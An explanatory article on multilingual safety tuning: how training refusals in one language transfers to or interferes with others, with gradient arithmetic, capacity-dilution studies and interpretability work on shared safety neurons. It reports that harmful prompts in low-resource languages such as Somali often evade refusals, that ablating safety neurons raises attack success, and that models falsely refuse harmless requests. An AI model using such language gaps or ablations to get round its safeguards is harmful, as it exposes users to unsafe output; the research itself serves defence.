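# Does adding safety data in one language help or harm safety in others?

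## How training in one language can change a model's behaviour in another

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text in many languages, with far more English than any other language, and then teach it to follow instructions. Safety tuning then trains the model further to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

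Most safety tuning happens in English, and so does most research on it. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) counted 118 English-only safety papers at the main language processing conferences in 2024, against 35 that covered any other language. They also looked at 24 leading models with published technical reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and testing in more than one.

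It is not obvious how adding safety examples in one language affects a model's behaviour in others. A Polish example might make the model safer in Czech, make it less safe or have no effect there, and it might also reduce the model's general ability.

### What safety tuning trains and how researchers score it

A false refusal occurs when a model declines a harmless request. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running computer program), although this request shares little more than a verb with asking how to kill a person. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models on such contrasts, using 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A model that declined all of them would be harmless but useless. False refusals were common in early chat models. Llama 2, with the instructions its developer, Meta, originally supplied, fully refused 38% of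 the safe prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. For the Python request, the example answer is the command that stops the program, and for the other request it is a refusal. Training lowers a number called the loss, which for SFT is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and if it gives a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7.

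Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the DPO update into a part that raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and a part that lowers that of the rejected answer. Both parts have the same weight, which is large while the model still separates the pair poorly and shrinks as the gap widens. A refusal is the preferred answer to the request about killing a person, but the rejected answer to the Python request. Without pairs in which the refusal is rejected, a data set does not directly train the model to keep answering requests like the Python one.

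The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. Another model now usually judges which answers are harmful. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used two classifiers and a third model to settle disagreements. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used a single judge, so the percentages in the two papers are not strictly comparable.

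A model with a low ASR can also refuse many harmless requests. On the translated requests in Neuwinger and colleagues' 60-language test, the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B both had an ASR of 0.4%, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the harmless requests and Qwen refused 3.5%. The true rates of false refusal may be somewhat lower, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

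Language consistency is the share of answers given in the language of the question. Measuring it can reveal a failure that the attack success rate (ASR) does not. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B almost always declined with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the request. This counts as a safe answer even though it is a poor one for a Slovak speaker who doesn't read English.

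A high-resource language has a lot of text in the model's training data, and a low-resource language has little. Studies draw the line between them differently. Krasnodębska and colleagues class Polish and Czech as low-resource among their 12 European languages, yet both have far more text than Somali. Models can be far less safe in low-resource languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them in English but 7% in Somali, and Gemma-2-9B, the best of the four, refused all of them in English and 60% in Somali. A missing refusal is not always a successful attack, because a model that is weak in Somali may produce an answer too muddled to hurt anyone. A model can also be safer in translation than in English. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B's attack success rate fell from 13.0% in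 English to 5.3% in translation, while Olmo-3.1-32B's rose from 0% to 13.7%.

### Why languages affect one another at all

An ordinary multilingual model uses largely the same parameters to process a request in English and a request in Somali, so training that changes them to improve its English answers can also change its Somali ones. Transfer is an improvement in one language caused by training in another, and interference is a deterioration caused in the same way. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) traces both to shared parameters. The more parameters two examples share, the greater the potential for either effect.

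Languages share a model's parameters to varying degrees. In *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) trained small two-language models and identified which parameters each language did not need. The languages shared more in the lower layers of the network than in the upper ones, and some parameters mattered for only one language. According to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), languages are largely separable inside a model but overlap where they are similar, so a safety filter developed in English might work partly in Spanish or Portuguese and less well in more distant languages.

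### The gradient rule

A short calculation shows when sharing helps and when it hurts. Write θ for the full list of parameters, Lₛ for the loss on examples in language s and Lₜ for the loss on examples in language t. The gradient gₛ records, for every parameter, how fast Lₛ rises as that parameter increases; gₜ does the same for Lₜ. To lower the loss in language s, plain gradient descent moves every parameter a little against gₛ:

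θ′ = θ − ηgₛ

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. For a short move, the change in any smooth function is close to its slope times the distance moved, added up over all parameters. Applied to language t, which took no part in the training step, this gives

Lₜ(θ′) − Lₜ(θ) ≈ gₜ · (θ′ − θ) = −η(gₛ · gₜ)

The dot stands for multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the product is positive, the loss in language t falls, which is transfer. If it is negative, the loss rises, which is interference. A product near zero means no effect at this order of approximation. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this approximation in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to find which training examples had helped or harmed a given prediction.

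In a model with two parameters, if gₛ = (3, 1) and η = 0.01, the step lowers the first parameter by 0.03 and the second by 0.01.

- If gₜ = (2, −1), the product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and the loss in language t falls by about 0.05. Language s itself gains 0.10, since gₛ · gₛ = 10, so language t gets half the benefit without a single example of its own.
- If gₜ = (−1, 2), the product is −3 + 2 = −1, and the loss in language t rises by about 0.01.
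- If gₜ = (1, −3), the product is 3 − 3 = 0. The change to the first parameter helps language t by 0.03, the change to the second hurts it by 0.03, and nothing shows in the total.

Two gradients can be close to perpendicular over the whole model and still conflict in parts of it. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) followed a model through joint training on mathematics and question answering. The two gradients stayed close to perpendicular overall, but they consistently conflicted in some modules of the network and consistently agreed in others, and the model later got worse at mathematics. These were two subjects rather than two languages, but the same arithmetic applies to gradients from different languages.

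The approximation is good for single steps. Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in loss for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In their study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation for language models under DPO.

The formula holds only for small steps, because it treats the loss as a straight slope and real losses curve. Suppose that in the example with gₜ = (2, −1) the loss in language t curves upward with a second derivative of 10 in every direction, which adds 50η² to the loss. At η = 0.01 this adds 0.005, so the loss falls by 0.045 instead of 0.05. At η = 0.1 the curvature cancels the fall and the loss stays the same. At η = 0.2 the loss rises by 1, so the same training example now harms language t, even though the step is in the same direction. The formula also assumes plain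 gradient descent. The optimizers that developers use, such as Adam, rescale the step for each parameter, so the product has to use the rescaled step in place of gₛ.

The gradients for both languages change during training, so two languages may help each other early on and interfere with each other later. The total effect is roughly the sum of the effects of the individual steps, so a single measurement at the start cannot determine it.

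The rule is also symmetric. Since gₛ · gₜ equals gₜ · gₛ, a step on English examples changes the loss on Somali by as much as a step on Somali examples changes the loss on English, provided that both start from the same parameters and use the same η. Sundararajan and Krichene (2022), in *Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, build on this symmetry to prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, each person whose data trains a model gives and receives equal influence on average. Yet measured effects between languages are often unequal. *Interference Matrix* (2025), which covers 83 languages, found that interference is asymmetric. One possible explanation is that a run on English and a run on Somali have different parameters after the first step, and therefore different gradients from then on.

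Equal changes in loss can come with very different changes in attack success rate (ASR). If training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.01 to 0.1, the loss halves, from 4.6 to 2.3, but the model still fails to give that refusal nine times out of ten. A slightly larger drop in loss might turn most answers into refusals.

The result also depends on which loss is used for language t. In Polish, for example, the loss for declining harmful requests and the loss for answering harmless ones have different gradients. The gradient of an English safety example can have a positive dot product with the first and a negative one with the second, in which case the same training step makes the model safer but less useful in Polish.

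### Four ways to arrange the training

Data mixing means training one model on examples from several languages in chosen proportions. Krasnodębska and colleagues compared four training sets: equal shares of 12 languages (34,668 examples), six high-resource languages (17,334), English alone (2,889) and every language except English (31,779). These sets differ in size as well as composition, which makes it harder to attribute a result to the choice of languages.

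An adapter is a small set of added parameters that developers train while keeping the original model fixed. The most common kind is LoRA. Several languages can share one adapter, or each can have its own.

Language-specific parameters are those the model uses only for one language or language family. Under the gradient rule, a parameter used only for Somali has a zero in the English gradient and adds nothing to the product of the Somali and English gradients, so it causes neither interference nor transfer between the two languages.

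Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models into one model, for instance by averaging them. A similar method adds a "safety vector", a fixed set of changes to the weights, to a model that has lost some of its safety.

### Three views

Researchers have offered three accounts of how safety tuning works across languages. The first is that languages compete for a model's fixed number of parameters, so each added language leaves fewer for the others. The resulting interference is called capacity dilution, and much of the theory behind it comes from machine translation. The second is that a model learns safety once and uses it in all its languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) takes this view. It identifies pathways inside the model that serve safety in several languages and targets them in training. The third is that each language needs its own safety data, because what a model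 learns in English mostly does not carry over to other languages. Supporters can cite *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which found that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than a tenth of the refusal signal seen in English in most combinations of language and model. For a developer with good English data, the first account suggests limiting the added languages or giving them their own parameters, the second suggests improving the safety mechanisms that languages share, and the third suggests collecting safety examples in every language the model is meant to serve.

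## The view that languages compete for a model's capacity

*Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) gives the usual explanation of capacity dilution, which is that languages share many parameters but each also needs some of its own, so enough languages can use up the model's capacity. Somali safety examples would then improve refusals in Somali partly by taking capacity from English.

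The evidence for this view comes mostly from machine translation and from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. When a developer adds languages without enlarging the model or the dataset, each language gets fewer parameters and less text. Capacity dilution refers only to the shortage of parameters, but several early experiments changed both the parameters and the text available to each language.

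### Translation into and out of English

In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019), Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues trained a single network to translate between English and 102 other languages. Their 25 billion sentence pairs were spread very unevenly, from tens of thousands for some languages to almost 2 billion for others. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each of the 204 directions, 102 into English and 102 out of it. Most of these had about 375 million parameters, while the joint model had about 400 million for all 204 directions.

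They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the word sequences match those of a human translation. The averages were as follows.

| | 25 languages with most data | 52 in between | 25 with least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, separate models | 37.61 | 31.41 | 21.63 |
| Into English, joint model for all directions | 33.85 | 30.25 | 26.96 |
| Into English, joint model for this direction only | 36.61 | 33.66 | 30.56 |
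| Out of English, separate models | 29.34 | 17.50 | 11.72 |
| Out of English, joint model for all directions | 28.03 | 16.91 | 12.75 |
| Out of English, joint model for this direction only | 28.75 | 17.32 | 12.98 |

For translation into English, the joint model was 3.8 points worse than the separate models on the languages with the most data and 5.3 points better on those with the least. One would expect this pattern if the joint model had too little capacity for all the languages.

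Joint training helped much more with translation into English than out of it. On the languages with the least data, a joint model that only translated into English beat the separate models by 8.9 points, while one that only translated out of English beat them by 1.3. Arivazhagan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the language pairs share in each direction. Every sentence pair translated into English trains the model to write the same language, even though the input varies. Translation out of English is a separate task for each target language, so training the model to write French does little to help it write Zulu.

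They also trained models on 10, 25, 50 and 102 languages and compared the ten languages common to all four. Quality fell for all ten as the number of languages grew, especially for those with medium or large amounts of data. But the extra languages often helped with pairs that had no training examples. The Belarusian to Russian score rose from 36.3 with 10 languages to 50.3 with 102, although French to Chinese fell from 15.1 to 11.8. A language without its own safety data is in a similar position to these untrained pairs, so a loss on the trained languages doesn't by itself mean a loss on the untrained ones.

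If languages compete for parameters, adding more should help. A deeper model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 29.46, 17.67 and 12.52 when translating out of English, above the separate models in all three groups. A wider, shallower model of the same size scored 28.36, 16.66 and 11.14. The arrangement of the parameters mattered as much as their number, so a parameter count is at best a rough measure of capacity.

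### The "curse of multilinguality"

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) gave the problem its best-known name, the curse of multilinguality, in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained models to fill in missing words in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages, then tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell across all languages. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

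Widening the network as languages were added removed part of the loss. A wider model for 30 languages matched the original model for 7, but an even wider model for 100 did not. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary, the fixed list of text fragments from which a model builds words. All their models had 150,000 fragments, so each language had a smaller share when there were 100. When they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 fragments and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters constant, average accuracy rose by 2.8%. Part of the loss therefore came from a shortage of suitable fragments. Safety tuning would not normally worsen that shortage, because it leaves the vocabulary unchanged.

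### Conflicting gradients

Neither experiment observed competition inside the network. Wang and colleagues looked for it in a 2020 study of small two-language models, comparing models trained on one language with models trained on that language and English. With English added, the average score fell from 86.9 to 84.7 on recognising names in text and from 91.4 to 88.4 on labelling parts of speech.

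This can also happen to low-resource languages. Telugu, with only 0.3 million training sentences, dropped from 82.1 to 76.2 on names, while Swahili, with 0.2 million, rose from 85.1 to 86.1. Swahili seems to have gained because the single-language comparison model began to memorise its few sentences instead of learning from them. When the researchers cut French and Russian to 100,000 sentences each, the two-language models did better than the single-language ones there as well. A second language can help just by keeping the model from memorising a small data set, which matters for safety tuning because its data sets are often small.

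They then measured gradients every ten training steps and compared them using cosine similarity, which is the dot product from the gradient rule divided by the lengths of the two gradients. It runs from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as the dot product. Early in training, the similarity was negative for both Arabic with English and French with English, and lower for Arabic. Two batches of English had a positive similarity at the same stage.

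Giving each language its own feedforward layers, the parts of the network that process each text fragment separately, raised the name-recognition score back to 86.5. But it sharply reduced transfer between the languages. The average score for a model trained to recognise names in one language and tested in the other fell from 57.4 to 13.8.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *HLT-MT*, found similar conflicts in a translation model when they measured translation from English into ten languages. The gradient for Czech conflicted strongly with those for German and Hindi. Compared with separate models, an ordinary joint model scored lower on French (36.3 to 34.2 BLEU) and Czech (22.3 to 20.9) and higher on Gujarati (7.9 to 13.2). Yang and colleagues then trained the high-resource languages first and gave them a few modules of their own at the top of the network. Without a pretrained starting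 model, this raised the high-resource average from 24.9 to 26.0 and left the low-resource average almost unchanged (17.8 to 18.1). About half of the high-resource gain came from the order of training alone. The gradients also became more alike under the full method.

Opposed gradients are evidence of interference, but they don't prove that the model has run out of parameters. Data in two languages can push the same parameter in opposite directions even when the network has spare parameters. To find out whether a lack of capacity causes the interference, one has to enlarge the model and see whether the interference goes away.

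### What happens in larger models

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, did this with translation models of 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters. They measured interference as

I = (L_separate − L_joint) / L_separate

where L_separate is the loss of a model trained on one language pair and L_joint is the loss on that pair of a model trained on several. A negative value means interference and a positive value means transfer. In one test, English to Spanish had 15.2 million sentence pairs, about a fifth of the training data. The two smaller models had severe interference, the 176-million model had none, and the largest did better than a model trained on Spanish alone.

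Interference depended on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data. The 176-million model with 15.2 million Spanish pairs behaved much like the 44-million model with 3.8 million, and both have about 12 parameters per pair. Even with 32 times as many pairs in other languages as the 3.8 million in Spanish, the largest model's loss on Spanish was more than 10% lower than that of a model trained on Spanish alone. For translation into English, interference appeared only in the smallest model, and only when it had far more data than it could absorb.

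One of their results counts against the simplest version of the capacity view, in which each language uses up its own share of the model. They divided a fixed amount of other-language data among 1, 4 or 14 languages. On this view, 14 should have done the most damage. Instead, dividing the data helped slightly when Spanish had few examples and made little difference otherwise. Similarity between languages also mattered only when Spanish data was scarce. With 118,000 Spanish pairs, French helped more than Chinese, but with the full data set the difference mostly disappeared.

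Shaham and colleagues suspect that badly chosen sampling rates caused some of the severe interference in earlier work. Their results still show languages competing for capacity, but only when a model is small relative to its training data.

### Which languages help which

The broadest current measurement is by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. It covers 774 training runs with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Part of the work asks how much one language helps another during pretraining. The researchers train a model on the target language t alone for d tokens (a token is one fragment of text) and record its loss. They then train a second model on an even mix of t and a source language s, and count the tokens b it needs to reach the same loss on t. The transfer score is

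score(s → t) = −(b − 2d) / d

In the main comparison, d was 42 billion tokens and the models had 2 billion parameters. If the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are in the target language, the same amount as for the model trained on that language alone. The score is then 0, meaning the other language neither helped nor hurt. If the mixed model needs only 63 billion tokens, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5. A negative score means the model needed more target-language text than it would have without the other language.

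Language pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Sharing a language family also helped, but less. Both averages are negative, so a second language typically slowed learning even when the script was the same. Some languages clearly helped each other, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian.

Longpre and colleagues attribute the effect of script mainly to shared text fragments. Two other results fit this explanation. According to *ShapleyLaw* (2026), Japanese helps a model learn Chinese much more than Spanish does, though all three belong to different families, because Japanese and Chinese share a lot of vocabulary. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studied models that read text as images, so they have no vocabulary of fragments. In these models, adding languages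 in a familiar script harmed the original languages as much as adding languages in new scripts did.

English was among the five best source languages for 19 of 30 targets, followed by French with 16, Spanish with 13 and, less predictably, Hebrew with 11. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Russian as the main training language for a group of mostly Slavic languages. The two did about equally well until the main language took up half of the data. Beyond that, when the other languages had little text left, Russian was slightly better, and a mixture of English and Russian was better than either alone.

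In *ATLAS*, when training on language A helped language B, training on B did not necessarily help A. Over all pairs, the correlation between the scores in the two directions was −0.11, which is practically no relationship. Pairs with the same script and family, such as French and Spanish or Russian and Ukrainian, were much more symmetric. Chinese and Farsi were very asymmetric, as were Russian and Vietnamese.

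This does not contradict the symmetry of the gradient rule, which applies to single steps from the same parameters. The score covers a whole training run and counts tokens instead of changes in loss. If the model is learning a language slowly at that stage, it may need many extra tokens to make up for a small increase in loss, so two languages that harm each other equally could get different scores.

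Most of the scores are also estimates. The researchers measured about 90 directly, among ten languages, and predicted the rest from how a multilingual model's losses changed when it was trained further on one language at a time. The predictions explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores. Prediction errors would tend to hide some of the symmetry, so the −0.11 figure is better evidence that symmetry shouldn't be assumed than that there is none.

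### The cost of adding languages

*ATLAS* also contains a formula for the loss in one language when a model trains on K languages in equal amounts:

L(K, N, D) = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss due to limited parameters, and the third is the loss due to limited data. A, B, α and β are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their runs, which had up to 50 languages.

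The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04 for the exponents that describe the effect of the number of languages. The positive φ means that adding languages makes a shortage of parameters worse (capacity dilution), while the negative ψ means that it makes a shortage of data less serious (transfer). Quadrupling the number of languages while keeping N and D the same multiplies the parameter term by 4^0.11, or about 1.16, and the data term by 4^−0.04, or about 0.95.

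A developer who wants to support four times as many languages without a higher loss in any of them has to restore both terms to their old values. For a model that already balances size and data in the cheapest way, the cheapest solution is

- N′/N = 4^(φ/α) ≈ 1.4
- D′/D = 4^(ψ/β) ≈ 0.68

Each language then needs 32% less text. Since there are four times as many languages, the total grows by a factor of 4 × 0.685, or 2.74.

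Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters and trains on 50 billion tokens in each of 10 languages, 500 billion in all. A model for 40 languages would need 2.8 billion parameters and about 34 billion tokens per language, or 1.37 trillion in all. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or 3.84. Training four separate 10-language models would take 4 times as much compute as training one. By this estimate, the curse of multilinguality is mild, and the joint model takes slightly less compute to train than the four separate models. However, it takes more compute to run, because every answer, including every answer in English, comes from a model 40% larger.

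The formula also implies that adding languages raises the loss when the parameter term makes up more than about 27% of the parameter and data terms combined, and lowers it below that share. If the number of languages grows by 1% while N and D stay the same, the parameter term rises by about 0.11% and the data term falls by about 0.04%, so the two changes cancel at a share of 0.04 / (0.11 + 0.04). A small model with plenty of text is above this threshold. The published ratios imply α ≈ 0.45 and β ≈ 0.15. When size and data are balanced to use the least compute, the parameter term's share is β / (α + β), or roughly 25%, so the gain and the harm almost cancel.

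*ATLAS* also found that the loss rose steadily as the number of languages grew, which may seem to conflict with this result. But the total amount of text in those runs was fixed. When 50 languages share 25 billion tokens equally, each gets half a billion, and a good part of the rise must come from having so little text per language.

In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) removed this complication by comparing models trained on the same amount of text per language. When they increased the number of languages from 12 to 200 in small models, with at most 590 million parameters active at a time, the loss on the original 12 rose. They then tried models with 32 "experts", alternative blocks of parameters that the model uses one at a time for each token. This adds parameters without adding much computation, and it cut the rise in loss by 83%. The result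 is the clearest evidence here that a shortage of parameters causes some of the interference. They also found that even when the average loss returned to its original level, many of the 12 languages were still worse off.

The work on models that read images of text had a similar result. It also kept the data for each language constant, and performance on the original languages fell as more languages were added. Using a larger model more than made up for the loss.

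At 3 billion parameters, the effect can be too small to notice. Foroutan and colleagues gave English 40 billion of 100 billion tokens and divided the rest among other languages, increasing the number of languages from 25 to 400. With languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. This was an easy test because most of the added languages had very little text. When the researchers gave small languages a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, about 1%. They attribute the increase to limited capacity combined with noisy data in low-resource languages.

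There is a mathematical argument that the curse is avoidable in principle. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) studies embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent pieces of text. It proves that the capacity needed to represent every language well grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 takes no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The paper still found a curse in trained models. The proof concerns what a good arrangement of the numbers could achieve, and ordinary training may not find such an arrangement.

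### Five predictions for safety tuning

None of these studies tested refusals, so the following predictions are inferences from results on translation and pretraining. They can be checked by tuning a model in one language and testing it in others.

1. Small models should suffer more. If a developer adds safety examples in ten languages to a model with 1 billion parameters and to one with 70 billion, the small model should lose more of its safety in English or more of its general ability. This has the best support of the five, since both the translation experiments and the *ATLAS* formula imply it.

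2. Related languages should help each other more. Polish examples should lower the attack success rate (ASR) in Czech more than Japanese examples do. If shared text fragments are the reason, script should matter as well as ancestry, and Polish should help Czech more than Ukrainian, which is also Slavic but uses Cyrillic. The advantage should be greatest where the target language has few safety examples of its own, because similarity made little difference to Spanish translation once there was plenty of Spanish data.

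3. Transfer should be asymmetric. An experiment in which English examples make a model safer in Swahili would say little about whether Swahili examples make it safer in English. Languages with the same script and family, such as French and Spanish, should be more even.

4. Low-resource languages should gain most from high-resource ones. A model tuned on English and a little Somali should improve on one tuned on the Somali alone by more than a little Somali improves a model tuned on English. The cases of Telugu, Urdu and Pashto make this less certain. There is also a difference in the data. In translation, a low-resource language has few examples of the task itself, whereas a developer can translate the same safety examples into every language. Somali would then have as much safety data as English, and only its share of the pretraining text would be small.

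5. Recognising harm should transfer better than answering in the right language. Translation into English improved far more from joint training than translation out of it, which suggests that models share what they learn about understanding a sentence more easily than what they learn about writing one. After tuning in English, a model might decline harmful requests in Slovak but do so in English. GPT-OSS-20B's stock English refusal fits this pattern, although one model with one fixed sentence is thin evidence.

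### Where the comparison with safety tuning is weak

Safety tuning is a small update to a model that has already learned its languages. The largest training set that Krasnodębska and colleagues used had 34,668 examples, while the translation model for 103 languages was trained on 25 billion sentence pairs, about 700,000 times as many. The models that showed interference were small for the amount they had to learn, and a few thousand refusals are unlikely to be too much for a model with billions of parameters.

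The *ATLAS* formula does not apply directly either. K is the number of languages a model is trained on from the start. If a model was already trained on Polish, adding Polish safety examples doesn't change K, so the formula, taken literally, implies no extra demand on capacity. It also covers only the loss on ordinary text, not the attack success rate (ASR).

Languages can interfere with each other even when a model has enough parameters. In pretraining experiments by Foroutan and colleagues, when new languages were introduced partway through training, the loss on the earlier ones rose for a while, then fell as training on all of them continued. Safety tuning in a single new language might stop before any such recovery, or leave out the English examples needed for it. The gradient conflicts that Wang and colleagues measured are less concerning, because they were most evident early in pretraining,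 and a finished model is well past that stage.

A real shortage of capacity could return if the developer trains only a small adapter, because the new behaviour in every language then has to fit into the adapter's few parameters, even if the original model has billions. None of the experiments above tested this case.

Safety tuning also teaches nearly the same behaviour in every language. A model should refuse a request for help with killing a person in both French and Czech, and only the wording differs. In translation out of English, the correct output for French is wrong for Czech, so the closest parallel to safety tuning is translation into English, where all languages share the output. In that direction, low-resource languages gained most, and Shaham and colleagues found interference only in their smallest model. On that comparison, even the evidence for competition gives reason to expect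 a good deal of transfer in safety tuning.

Safety data in one language can also cause harm in another because the model's behaviour is shared between them. If Polish examples teach a model to refuse too readily, it may start to decline harmless requests in Czech as well. A larger model would not prevent this, because the cause is not a lack of capacity.

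## The view that safety is learned once and shared across languages

If a model uses a single mechanism to refuse harmful requests in every language, its developer may not need safety data for each language. English examples that strengthen the mechanism would also make the model safer in Korean, Bengali and languages the developer never tested.

### How one mechanism could serve many languages

When someone asks a language model in Korean for help killing a person, its first layers turn the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. These partly resemble the lists for the same request in English. In later layers, some units respond more to harmful requests than to harmless ones. If they respond strongly enough, a refusal becomes the most likely answer, and the last layers produce its wording.

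Training on English refusals changes the parameters of those units, which the Korean request also uses. In terms of the gradient rule, the English and Korean gradients agree on these parameters. The model would still need enough Korean text in pretraining to represent Korean requests properly, but it wouldn't need Korean refusals.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the internal signals for refusal are nearly parallel across languages, but that models separate harmful from harmless requests less well outside English.

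### An early success with toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) provided the first strong evidence for transfer in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English pairs, each a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that were likely to draw out toxic text, and sampled 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts for which mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) wrote at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% before training to 3.9% after. For Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The larger models probably improved less because the researchers trained only adapters for them, with under 2% of the parameters. All six models became somewhat less fluent.

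To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues searched mGPT for the neurons responsible. A neuron in a feedforward layer responds to certain patterns in the text so far and makes certain words more likely to come next. Of 196,608 neurons, they found 36 that promoted toxic words and were active on English prompts. Some promoted words with similar meanings in several languages, and the group also responded to toxic prompts in other languages. Turning these neurons down cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. The English training had reduced their activity in every language.

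After the English safety training, the toxicity of mGPT's most toxic continuations fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in its pretraining data. It fell more in languages where the model's internal representations made it easier to match a sentence with its English translation (a correlation of 0.73). One would expect this if the English training works through representations the languages share.

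The experiment included no low-resource languages, because the tool that scored toxicity did not support them. It also tested whether models avoid toxic words, which is easier than refusing harmful requests because a model can do it without detecting that a request is harmful. Earlier studies of harmful requests had found only limited transfer from English.

### Finding the shared units

Two studies from 2026 looked for the units in a model that cause it to refuse requests. Each compared the model's behaviour on harmful and harmless requests, one language at a time.

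Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention layers, which carry information between parts of a text. They switched off each neuron and measured how much the model's output representation changed, using 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In every layer they listed the 3% of neurons that mattered most for the harmful requests, then removed any that were also in the top 3% for the harmless ones. The two lists overlapped by more than 90%, so fewer than 0.3% of the neurons remained. The neurons that remained for both English and Bengali, for example, are the shared safety neurons for Bengali.

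The neurons that Bengali shares with English may not be the ones that Korean shares with English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that English is the hub and that each language connects to it by a partly different route, which is a weaker claim than saying all languages share one mechanism.

*Who Bridges Safety?* scored neurons in the feedforward layers by how much they contribute to writing a refusal. It then looked for connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. Two neurons count as connected if they are active together more consistently on harmful requests than on harmless ones, or if resetting the first to its usual level for harmless requests changes the second more than resetting a randomly chosen neuron would. The connections that appear in both English and another language form the two languages' shared safety pathways.

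Both studies found that languages with more shared units had lower attack success rates. This fits the theory, but a language with a lot of pretraining text might have more shared units and also be safer for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues also report that low-resource languages have fewer safety neurons of their own, which is hard to reconcile with their overlap figures. The harmful and harmless neuron lists overlapped by 94.7% in English and 91.0% in Bengali, averaged over three models. If the lists are equally long, removing the overlap leaves more neurons in Bengali than in English.

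### What happens without them

The researchers then suppressed the safety units and counted harmful answers to two sets of translated requests, AdvBench-x and MultiJail. Suppressing the same number of random units changed the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 3 percentage points. Suppressing the safety units raised it much more, by the percentage points listed below.

| Units and model | Requests | All safety units of each language | Only those shared with English |
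|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 26 | 9 |
| Neurons, Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 33 | 12 |
| Neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench-x | 37 | 6 |
| Neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 36 | 6 |
| Pathways, Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 50 | 59 |
| Pathways, Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 33 | 35 |
| Pathways, Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench-x | 29 | 21 |
| Pathways, Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 17 | 10 |

These figures are averages over languages. The languages that shared the most pathways with English were the safest to begin with and lost the most safety.

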